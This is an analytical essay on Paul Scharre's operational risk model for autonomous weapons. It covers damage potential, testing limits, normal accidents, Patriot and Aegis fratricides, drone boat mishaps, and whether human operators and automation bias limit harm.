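# Scharre's operational risk model of autonomous weapons and the runaway gun

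## What does the model say, and what is a runaway gun?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, finds and attacks targets without waiting for a person to approve each one. Most public debate about these weapons concerns law and morality, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who answers for a wrongful death. Paul Scharre's operational risk model concerns safety. Scharre compares the damage a malfunctioning weapon can do with and without a person approving each attack, and concludes that the same malfunction can do far more damage without that approval.

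Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who served as a sniper in Afghanistan and then worked as a civilian analyst in the Pentagon. There he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He later joined the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He sketched his argument in *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One in April 2015, and set it out in full in a CNAS report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, in February 2016. The image of the runaway gun comes from his book *Army of None* (2018).

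The 2016 report opens by asking how the risk of using an autonomous weapon differs from the risk of using other weapons. Scharre mainly compares it with a weapon of the same kind that keeps a person in charge of choosing targets. He assumes that the autonomous weapon does its job under most conditions and that its attacks comply with the laws of war. He admits that people can contest this, but he thought it already held in 2016 for a few settings, such as undersea warfare or attacks on military vehicles with no civilians present, provided that operators used the weapon only briefly and within a small area. These assumptions make his argument harder to dismiss, because even someone who expects machines to become better than soldiers at recognising targets still has to say what happens when the machine gets it wrong.

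### Control, and losing it

The model starts with autonomous systems in general, including toasters and thermostats. An operator keeps effective control over such a system by predicting what it will do in a given setting, including where it will fail, and by correcting it when it departs from what the operator wanted. Scharre calls any loss of that control a failure. Causes include software bugs, broken parts, hackers, changes in the weather and the operator's own mistakes. Risk consists of the probability of losing control and the damage the system could do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself.

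How soon anyone can correct it depends on the type of human control, and here Scharre used a scheme that he and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had applied to weapons a year earlier. As Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define them, the types are these:

- A semi-autonomous weapon (human in the loop) engages only targets that a human has chosen or approved.
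- A supervised autonomous weapon (human on the loop) engages targets by itself while a human watches and can halt it.
- A fully autonomous weapon (human out of the loop) selects and engages targets with no human able to intervene in time.

A homing missile that nobody can recall after launch belongs in the first group. The person who fires it has picked the target, and the missile searches such a small area for such a short time that it should encounter nothing else. Current Department of Defense policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), similarly treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as something an operator can select, but not a model of tank. Supervised weapons are common. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing defences of this type, mostly against missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot.

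A weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent. A landmine is a crude mechanism, but no human is in the loop once a soldier has armed it. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as a subclass of "autonomous weapon systems", but Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there is still no agreement on what the term means.

The most important failure in a weapon is what the Pentagon calls an unintended engagement. Scharre used the 2012 definition, which covers any use of force that damages people or objects the human operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the laws of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2023 definition covers force against anyone or anything that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". It keeps the clause on collateral damage but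 no longer requires the force to damage those people or objects, so on its face a missile that narrowly misses a friendly aircraft would also count.

Scharre worries about civilian deaths, fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) and unintended escalation in a crisis. A weapon can cause escalation even when it identifies its target correctly. For example, a drone might recognise and destroy an enemy radar, a legitimate target, during a standoff in which its commander wanted no shooting, and that unintended attack could start a war.

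### Damage potential

The model's central quantity is damage potential, which Scharre defines as the amount of damage a failing system could do before a human operator could take corrective action. It has several components.

The first is inherent hazard, the harm that could follow if the system does its task wrongly. It depends on the task and the surroundings. A self-driving car has a higher inherent hazard than a toaster, and its hazard is higher on a crowded street than on a closed track. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people is more hazardous to civilians than one that targets only tanks or radars.

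The next factor in the model is the time between failure and correction. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits, which gives the operator a chance to notice trouble. With a supervised system, correction is delayed by the time it takes for signals to travel and for people to understand what they are seeing. With a fully autonomous system, the operator learns the result afterwards.

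Delay matters more the faster the system acts. Scharre's example is a self-driving car with a steering wheel. The wheel may well prevent a disaster at walking pace with an attentive driver, but at highway speed in dense traffic, with a driver who has stopped paying attention, he calls it "merely the illusion of control". By the same reasoning, a weapon that fires faster than its supervisor can react can have the damage potential of a fully autonomous one, even if it has a human on the loop according to its manual.

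For weapons, Scharre also considers the amount of ammunition on board and the geographic reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance can do vastly more harm than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. He asks commanders to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at one time, since a software flaw in one is likely to be in the rest.

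### One fault in four weapons

To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre imagines the same fault in four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical. In each, the target-recognition software classifies friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars.

The HARM is an American missile that homes in on radar emissions. It flies for about four and a half minutes and is of little use unless a pilot fires it at a known or likely radar. If the fault occurs, the missile can hit a wrong object only if one is in the seeker's view during the short time the seeker is active. The pilot can then choose not to fire any more missiles.

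The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives into a radar when it finds one. It can stay up for over two and a half hours, more than thirty times as long as the HARM, and its operators need only a rough idea of where enemy radars might be. It is therefore more likely to come across a wrong object. Operators can stop launching Harpies once they discover a fault, but they may have no way to recall the ones already in the air.

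Scharre concludes that the Harpy has greater damage potential than the HARM, though this doesn't quite fit his own definitions. A Harpy carries a single warhead, so one Harpy, like one HARM, can hit at most one wrong target. The Harpy's long search mainly changes the probability of that happening. The consequences grow only when several Harpies with the fault are in the air together and none can be recalled.

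The difference in consequences is much clearer with the two hypothetical drones, which carry several missiles and return to base. The semi-autonomous drone also searches a wide area, but when it finds what appears to be a radar, it sends the data, perhaps with an image, to a human controller and fires only after approval. If the controller approves a wrong target, the drone fires one missile at it, and the controller can hold back the rest. The fully autonomous drone fires without approval. If it had the fault, it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, over a flight that Scharre puts at 8 to 24 hours and possibly thousands of miles.

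The launch decision also changes. A pilot who fires a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands next to a block of flats, but someone who launches a Harpy or the autonomous drone can only judge whether attacking radars in the area is acceptable in general. Because a drone comes back, a commander might also send it on patrol before any fighting has begun, which nobody would do with a Harpy. Scharre points out that with a fully autonomous drone, this could amount to handing over the decision to start hostilities.

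### The model as a formula

Scharre gives no equation. His list of variables does suggest one, and the following is a reconstruction, not something he wrote:

damage = h × min(A, r × t) × N

Here h is the harm done by one wrong engagement, A is the number of shots the weapon carries, r is the number of wrong engagements per hour, t is the time in hours from the start of the failure until someone corrects it or the weapon stops by itself, and N is the number of weapons in use that share the fault. The "min" takes the smaller of the two quantities, because a weapon cannot fire more shots than it has or attack more wrong targets than it meets. Geographic reach has no separate variable, but a weapon that covers more ground meets more wrong targets, which raises r. A weapon that stays up longer has a larger t.

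An invented example shows how the terms interact. Twenty fully autonomous drones each carry four missiles on an eight-hour flight. All have the recognition fault from take-off, and each wrongly classifies an object as a radar once every two hours. Then r is 0.5 per hour and t is 8 hours, so each drone makes four wrong attacks, using all its missiles, and the fleet makes eighty.

Suppose each drone has its own supervisor, who halts it half an hour after its first error. If that error comes two hours into the flight, t is 2.5 hours and r × t is 1.25. Only whole missiles count, so each drone makes one wrong attack and the fleet makes twenty. A single supervisor with authority over the whole fleet could prevent more wrong attacks by grounding all twenty drones half an hour after the fleet's first error. If the encounters are evenly staggered, so that a different drone errs every six minutes starting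 six minutes after take-off, the fleet makes six wrong attacks.

The number of missiles the semi-autonomous version fires depends on its operators. If they recognise the error on their screens, they fire none. If one of them approves a wrong target, sees the result and alerts the others before anyone approves a second, the total is one. If twenty operators each approve one wrong target before the warning reaches them, the total is twenty, and if operators approve whatever the screen shows them, it is eighty again. In the formula, having a person present reduces the total only if that person can reject a wrong target and does so in time.

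It also shows that most of the qualities that raise damage potential, such as more missiles, longer flights and a wider search, are ones a military pays for. In the example, the magazine and the flight time run out together, so doubling only one would not change the damage, while doubling both would double it. The Pentagon's current policy limits these terms somewhat by requiring weapons to complete their engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to break off or ask for further input. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) notes that the limit on area was new in that version, and he interprets the requirement to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography.

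The arithmetic gives every wrong attack equal weight, although a single one in a crisis could do more harm than eighty in a war already under way. It also leaves out harm that involves no shooting. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, with the point that an armed machine that ignores commands is a problem even if it never fires, like a mad guard dog that everyone must avoid.

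A larger omission is probability. The formula covers only the consequences of a failure, while Scharre's definition of risk also includes its likelihood. If the fully autonomous fleet suffered its fault less than a quarter as often as the fleet with a supervisor for each drone, it would make fewer wrong attacks on average, even though each fault would cause eighty. In the book Scharre calls the argument that machines may err less than people a "red herring", and says that what matters is how much damage a failure could cause and whether we can live with that risk. Stated that way, his argument leaves out likelihood, which is half of his own definition. His better reply, on the same page, is that the sensible alternative to a machine alone is the same machine with a person able to stop it. Both versions would then have the same software and the same faults, so the autonomous one could be the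 better choice only if the people added enough mistakes of their own, or if waiting for them was too great a disadvantage in battle.

The most alarming part of the argument concerns the factor N. Scharre writes that a whole fleet failing in the same way could be catastrophic, even if an autonomous weapon failed less often than one under human control. People also make mistakes, but they tend to make different ones, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make exactly the same error. John Hawley, an Army researcher who studied the shootdowns of friendly aircraft by American Patriot missile batteries in 2003, told Scharre that another person in the same seat would probably have assessed the situation differently.

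This seems right as a matter of degree. But N counts in full only if all the weapons meet the conditions that trigger the fault. A flaw that appears near one type of civilian transmitter affects only the drones that fly near one. Human errors are also not fully independent, because crews learn from the same manuals and look at the same displays. The Army's own investigation of the Patriot shootdowns faulted a culture of unquestioning trust in the system across the Patriot community.

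### The runaway gun

In chapter 12 of *Army of None*, Scharre illustrates the danger with a much simpler machine, a runaway machine gun. A machine gun normally fires for as long as the gunner holds the trigger. When the gunner lets go, a small metal catch called the sear springs into place and blocks the operating rod, the moving part that drives the firing cycle. Sears wear down with use. Once a sear is too worn to hold the rod, the gun keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger, until the ammunition runs out. The only way to stop it sooner is to break the links of the ammunition belt while keeping the barrel pointed somewhere safe.

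Scharre thought a runaway gun was a hypothetical danger until it happened at his own outpost in northeastern Afghanistan while he was out on patrol. A soldier tried to disassemble an M249 light machine gun without unloading it. When he removed the pistol grip, the sear came out with it. The bolt slammed forward and fired a round, and the recoil loaded the next one. The gun shot a line of holes across the far wall of the outpost until someone broke the ammunition belt, but nobody died.

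In a far worse accident in South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned on a firing range, swung towards a neighbouring gun position and fired 35 mm rounds into it, killing nine soldiers. An artillery officer risked her life trying to stop it. Scharre stresses that the gun was not an autonomous weapon, although some press reports described a robot on a rampage. The cause was probably mechanical, and people who knew the weapon told him that the barrel probably turned towards friendly troops by bad luck.

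The runaway gun is a good analogy for one part of the model. A person starts the firing, and after that each shot leads to the next without any further decision. Letting go of the trigger, the gunner's usual way to stop firing, has no effect. The harm then depends on how much ammunition is left (A in the formula) and how quickly someone can reach the belt (t).

The runaway gun analogy fits less well when it comes to what gets hit. A runaway gun fires blindly, and most of its bullets hit nothing that matters, as with the wall in Afghanistan. An autonomous weapon with a recognition fault still aims, and Scharre himself notes that its destruction "would not be random—it would be targeted". It may fire only once every two hours, but each shot goes to a target, so it can kill people without the bad luck involved in the deaths at the South African range.

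The gunner can still hear that something is wrong, keep the barrel pointed in a safe direction and break the ammunition belt to stop the gun. The runaway gun is therefore closer to a supervised weapon with a broken off switch, such as a ship's missile defence system whose crew can still cut the power, than to a fully autonomous drone beyond radio contact. No one is in a position to stop such a drone, and quite possibly no one knows that it has begun to fail. The comparison with a single gun also leaves out the risk of many weapons failing at once. Sears wear out one gun at a time, so a battalion's machine guns will not all run away together, but twenty drones with the same software might.

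## Why can testing not remove the failures?

Scharre argues that nobody can eliminate faults from a complex weapon, and that some failures are inevitable over a long enough period of use. He accepts that better design, testing and training make such faults rarer. For example, a fault that would make twenty drones attack the wrong targets does no harm if engineers find it before the drones enter service.

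### Sources of failure

The simplest cause of failure is bad code. Software averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, according to figures Scharre cites, and rigorous testing has cut that to between 0.1 and 0.5 in some cases. At those lower rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. NASA did reduce the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines.

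Parts that work separately can fail in combination, and testers cannot try every combination. A system of just fifty components, each with two possible states, has about a quadrillion (2^50) combinations.

A system's surroundings further multiply the number of possible situations. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. The designers knew about the date line, but no test had shown how crossing it would affect the software.

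Some failures become disasters because the operators cannot tell what the machine is doing. In 2009 the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots recognised within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. They then misunderstood the aircraft's behaviour and put it into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre blames the crash partly on poor displays and opaque automation. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, can be opaque even to their designers. He cites a 2015 study in which a network identified animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that look like static to people.

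In war, opponents also cause failures on purpose. They may hack the system. In 2015, two hackers showed that they could take over the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Opponents may also feed the system false data. A machine that receives the coordinates of its own base as a target may fire at them, whereas a human gunner would suspect a mistake. Or opponents may study what the machine reliably does and provoke it into doing that at the wrong moment, which requires no access to its software. Scharre's example of this last method comes from the stock market crash described below.

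### Normal accidents

Scharre takes the idea that failure is inevitable from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow defines a normal accident as one that arises from unforeseen interactions in a complex, tightly coupled system, where a failure in one part spreads quickly to the next and leaves little time to react. He calls these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because he thinks such systems will produce them sooner or later.

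The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, which blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Nobody died, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The Understanding Society blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Perrow's conclusion that "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

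Someone could have prevented each of these faults, but testers could hardly have foreseen the combination. Backups offer less protection than their number suggests, because a single event can disable several. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan withstood the shaking of the 2011 earthquake, and its backup generators started when the grid failed. The tsunami from the same earthquake then flooded the generators and disabled 12 of the 13.

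### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's main military example is the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which happened during the invasion of Iraq.

The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado. The Patriot's software classified it as a radar-homing missile, which would have been a valid target. Identification friend or foe (IFF), a separate system that lets aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars, should have exposed the mistake but failed. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, but its operator accepted the classification and authorised the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

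Commanders then kept the Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April a battery's radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The track probably came from electromagnetic interference, perhaps caused by an unusual arrangement of the soldiers' radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, not knowing or forgetting that it was in an automatic mode. In that mode "ready" amounted to an order to fire, and the battery fired. The missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why it hit the aircraft, though its seeker may have locked on by chance. IFF seems to have played no part, since the battery was not aiming at the F/A-18.

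Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents, but the term suits the second much better. In the second, interference, a mode setting and a misunderstood switch combined in a way that few testers would have thought to try. In the first, testing had already revealed the weak point to the Army, which went to war without fixing it. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed badly in many training exercises and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot crews had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

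### How rare is rare enough?

The Patriot's error rate depends on whether one divides by engagements or by possible encounters with friendly aircraft. Its batteries carried out 11 engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a Patriot and a friendly aircraft, given 60 deployed batteries and 41,000 coalition flights. (Multiplying the two figures gives about 2.5 million, though no battery can have met every flight.) Two errors in two million encounters would be a rate of one in a million.

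A commander can use the 18% to judge how far to trust a Patriot's decision to shoot, and the one in a million is closer to what a pilot wants to know before flying past a Patriot.

Scharre uses the larger count to show how a reassuring test result can mislead. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 encounters, which sounds safe. Then

1,000,000 encounters × 1/10,000 = 100 fratricides.

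The total runs into the hundreds over several million encounters. The Patriot killed three airmen even though, by the rough estimate above, it did a hundred times better than this weapon.

The calculation assumes that every encounter carries the same risk, but real faults cluster. A weapon might identify 100,000 aircraft correctly and then misidentify every one that approaches at a certain angle with a broken transponder. If the tests did not include that situation, the measured rate is of little use in predicting how the weapon will perform in it.

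Even without this difficulty, showing that a weapon has a very low error rate takes a great many trials. By a standard statistical rule, a weapon that passes n independent trials without an error has an error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error, and a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million. Simulations can provide that many trials, but they cover only the conditions their designers thought to include.

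Organisations also misjudge small risks. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

### Opponents' machines

A military can test its weapons against each other, but not against an enemy's software, because the enemy keeps it secret. Scharre illustrates the danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the start to a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices collapsed.

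Researchers have disputed that account, and in 2015 the Justice Department charged a London trader with using his own algorithms to manipulate the market. If the charge was right, he helped cause the crash by exploiting the predictable behaviour of other people's programs. In either case, a firm could have tested its own program thoroughly and still not known how it would interact with the others.

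Exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. No comparable authority can halt a war. Scharre asks in *Army of None* whether autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems start or escalate fighting faster than people can intervene.

Bradford Tousley of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has objected that ships and missiles move too slowly for a war in milliseconds. He made an exception for cyberspace, where nothing has to travel through air or water. This is a good objection to the comparison with share trading. But the decision to launch can still take a fraction of a second, and a slow missile gives people time to prevent the damage only if someone can destroy it or call it back. A flash war at sea might unfold over minutes, which would give two governments very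 little time to work out that neither had meant to attack. After the first exchange, however, they would still have to choose whether to keep fighting, and the flash crash does not show that they would continue.

### Is failure really inevitable?

The claim is trivially true in one sense. If the chance of an error in each encounter is p, and encounters are independent, the chance of at least one error in n encounters is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For any device, this approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. But the size of p matters because it determines how soon an error is likely. With an error rate of 1 in 100 million, a campaign of a million encounters would have about a 1% chance of a fratricide, a risk many commanders would accept.

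Perrow needs the stronger claim that in some systems no amount of effort can make catastrophe rare enough. The sociologist Hopkins objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are badly defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), he challenges Perrow's central example, attributing the accident to failures of management.

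Engineers have also criticized Perrow's theory. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call it unnecessarily pessimistic. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also fault both Perrow and his optimistic rivals for confusing reliability with safety. The second Patriot shootdown shows why the distinction matters. Once the false track had appeared, the battery operated as it was set to, so more reliable launch equipment would not have saved the pilot, though a different switch might have. On this view, designers should look for dangerous interactions and constrain them, which is hard but not hopeless.

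A more optimistic rival school studies high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for years with very few accidents. Their staff expect things to go wrong and learn from near misses. Scharre's example is SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after it lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The programme controls the design, materials, construction and testing of the Navy's submarines. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because the earlier period includes the primitive submarines of the First World War. Still, four decades without the loss of a certified submarine is strong evidence that an organisation can delay "inevitable" accidents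 for a very long time.

The Navy crews who operate Aegis, the computerised air defence system on American cruisers and destroyers, are a closer parallel to autonomous weapons. In July 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, while the ship's data showed it climbing. The Navy overhauled its training in response, and Aegis crews became an example of how people can operate a highly automated weapon safely.

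Scharre replies that few military organisations meet these conditions. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, and he thinks it "effectively impossible" to impose SUBSAFE's standards on every autonomous weapon in every country. Even nuclear weapons have not always received such care. In 2007 an American B-52 carried six of them between two bases without its crew knowing. His reply seems right about armed forces in general, though it shifts the claim from complex machines to the organisations that own them.

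### The USS Gettysburg

The Aegis crews' reputation suffered in the early hours of 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The ships were in the Red Sea, under attack by drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi rebels. The first missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

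The Navy's investigators found faults in several systems at once. The ship's IFF had broken down repeatedly, and the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew on watch did not know that IFF was not working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they had tagged the two jets "unknown" and thought all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone then identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile. After the first report of the shooting, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

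Investigators put most of the blame on the ship's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis software.

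The incident bears on whether testing and good organisation can remove failures, even though a person decided to fire both missiles and no autonomous weapon was out of control. As with the Tornado, some people already knew about the IFF fault, and the investigators considered the incident entirely avoidable. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group. These facts fit Hopkins's kind of explanation better than Perrow's. But they give little support for relying on high-reliability organisations, because combat and a crowded schedule had weakened the habits that were supposed to keep Aegis safe.

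### Drone boats

The Navy's recent experiments with drone boats involve far more autonomy. In May 2025 it tried to launch 30 of them, many running software from the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and went idle, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, Anduril dismissed such reports as selective bad press from competitors.

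On 23 June a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the engine, but would not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California, and a second rammed it and vaulted over its deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

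These accidents happened during tests of new equipment, which are meant to find faults, so they are weak evidence of how often a mature system would fail. They are, however, a real example of the interaction problem, and the May exercise shows how one configuration error can disable many boats at once. They also show that a common remedy, making a machine stop when something goes wrong, can itself be dangerous. In May the stationary boats became a hazard to other vessels, and in July a boat was hit after it had stopped.

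## Does a human in the loop limit the damage?

Some faults will survive testing, so Scharre proposes limiting the damage they do in battle by having a person approve each attack. Even if this person fails to catch the first wrong attack, or causes it, the pause before the next one gives someone time to notice the error. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a stock market. In Perrow's terms, the operator loosens the coupling between one attack and the next.

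### Operator, moral agent and fail-safe

Scharre distinguishes three jobs that people do when a semi-autonomous weapon attacks. As essential operators, they do something the weapon needs in order to hit its target. As moral agents, they judge whether destroying the target justifies the likely harm to others. As fail-safes, they stop or redirect the weapon if it malfunctions or if circumstances change.

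An American aircrew did all three within seconds in April 1999, during the air war over Kosovo. The crew was sent to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia with a missile that the weapons officer steered using a camera in the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

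Engineers can automate the aiming and leave the other two jobs to people. They did this with C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at military bases. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its software marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to allow the shot. Scharre likes this arrangement because the software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, while the person can react to situations the designers did not foresee. That advantage shrinks if the operator sees only the software's tracks on a screen, because an error in the tracks also misleads the operator.

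### Petrov's judgment

The best-known human fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Petrov had orders to report any attack to his superiors, but he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do."

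Nobody knows how Petrov's superiors would have responded to a report of an attack, so he may not have saved the world single-handedly. But American officers also caught false alarms. In 1979 a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the North American air defence command, led officers to believe that a Soviet attack was under way, until early-warning radars showed otherwise. The next year a faulty chip produced a report of 2,200 incoming missiles, and President Carter's national security adviser was about to tell him when NORAD realised the mistake.

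Petrov and the officers of 1979 could check their alarms without relying on the machines that had failed. Petrov used his understanding of how a nuclear war would begin, and the officers used separate radars. All of them had minutes rather than seconds to think. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the British Tornado in 2003 had less evidence to check the software against, because the IFF system that should have exposed its error had also failed.

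### Did the Patriot crews prevent something worse?

Scharre nevertheless counts the Patriot as evidence for his view. He admits that human errors contributed to both shootdowns, but argues that operators prevented mass fratricide by quickly regaining control. He thinks the cause of the second shootdown was too unusual to have recurred, but that the misidentification of the Tornado might well have happened again if nobody had been there to halt the system. A day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it without killing anyone.

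There is little evidence for this claim about what would have happened. In the F-16 incident, the pilot ended the danger, not the Patriot crew. The main human intervention after the Tornado shootdown was the commanders' order to keep launchers on standby.

Patriots shot down one misidentified aircraft in the first five days of the invasion, and major combat lasted about six weeks. At that rate, fully autonomous Patriots would have shot down roughly eight in that time. This estimate rests on a single event, and it is too low if operators also rejected some false targets. Still, shooting down eight aircraft in six weeks would do far less damage than a weapon that attacks friendly forces until it runs out of missiles.

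The second shootdown is awkward for Scharre's argument because it involved a human check that commanders had just added. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they apparently wanted a "second look" before the system fired, while leaving it in automatic mode. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer whose "ready" order set off the shot, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

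### Automation bias

The logic of the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where tracks are more ambiguous, and its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, it advised crews not to use that mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army became too confident in it. Hawley urged the Army to be cautious in 1992, years before the shootdowns, but without success. After the shootdowns, a general asked how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

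Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. About 65% of those with the aid obeyed when it wrongly told them to act, although accurate instruments contradicted it.

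Knowledge of AI seems to affect how much people rely on it, though more knowledge does not always help. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave national security scenarios to 9,000 people in nine countries. Those who knew least about AI were the most reluctant to rely on it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this automation bias levelled off among people who knew more. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias.

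These results support Scharre's view that training can keep an operator from becoming a human in the loop "in name only". But a survey cannot reproduce the general's minute of panic, and well-trained people may work in an organisation that discourages doubt. The West Point researchers caution that senior commanders' decisions can create risks even if operators are not biased. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

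### Are human-machine teams really better?

Scharre hopes to avoid the weaknesses of both people and machines by combining them, and he uses chess as his example. World champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and a year later he started a form of chess in which people partner with computers. Scharre wrote in 2016 that these teams, called centaurs, were the best players in the world. He conceded in a footnote that people added nothing when they had only 30 to 60 seconds, and he expected this limit to rise until people no longer helped at any speed.

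That has largely happened. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, almost all games at the highest level now end in draws, so a human partner can do little to change the result.

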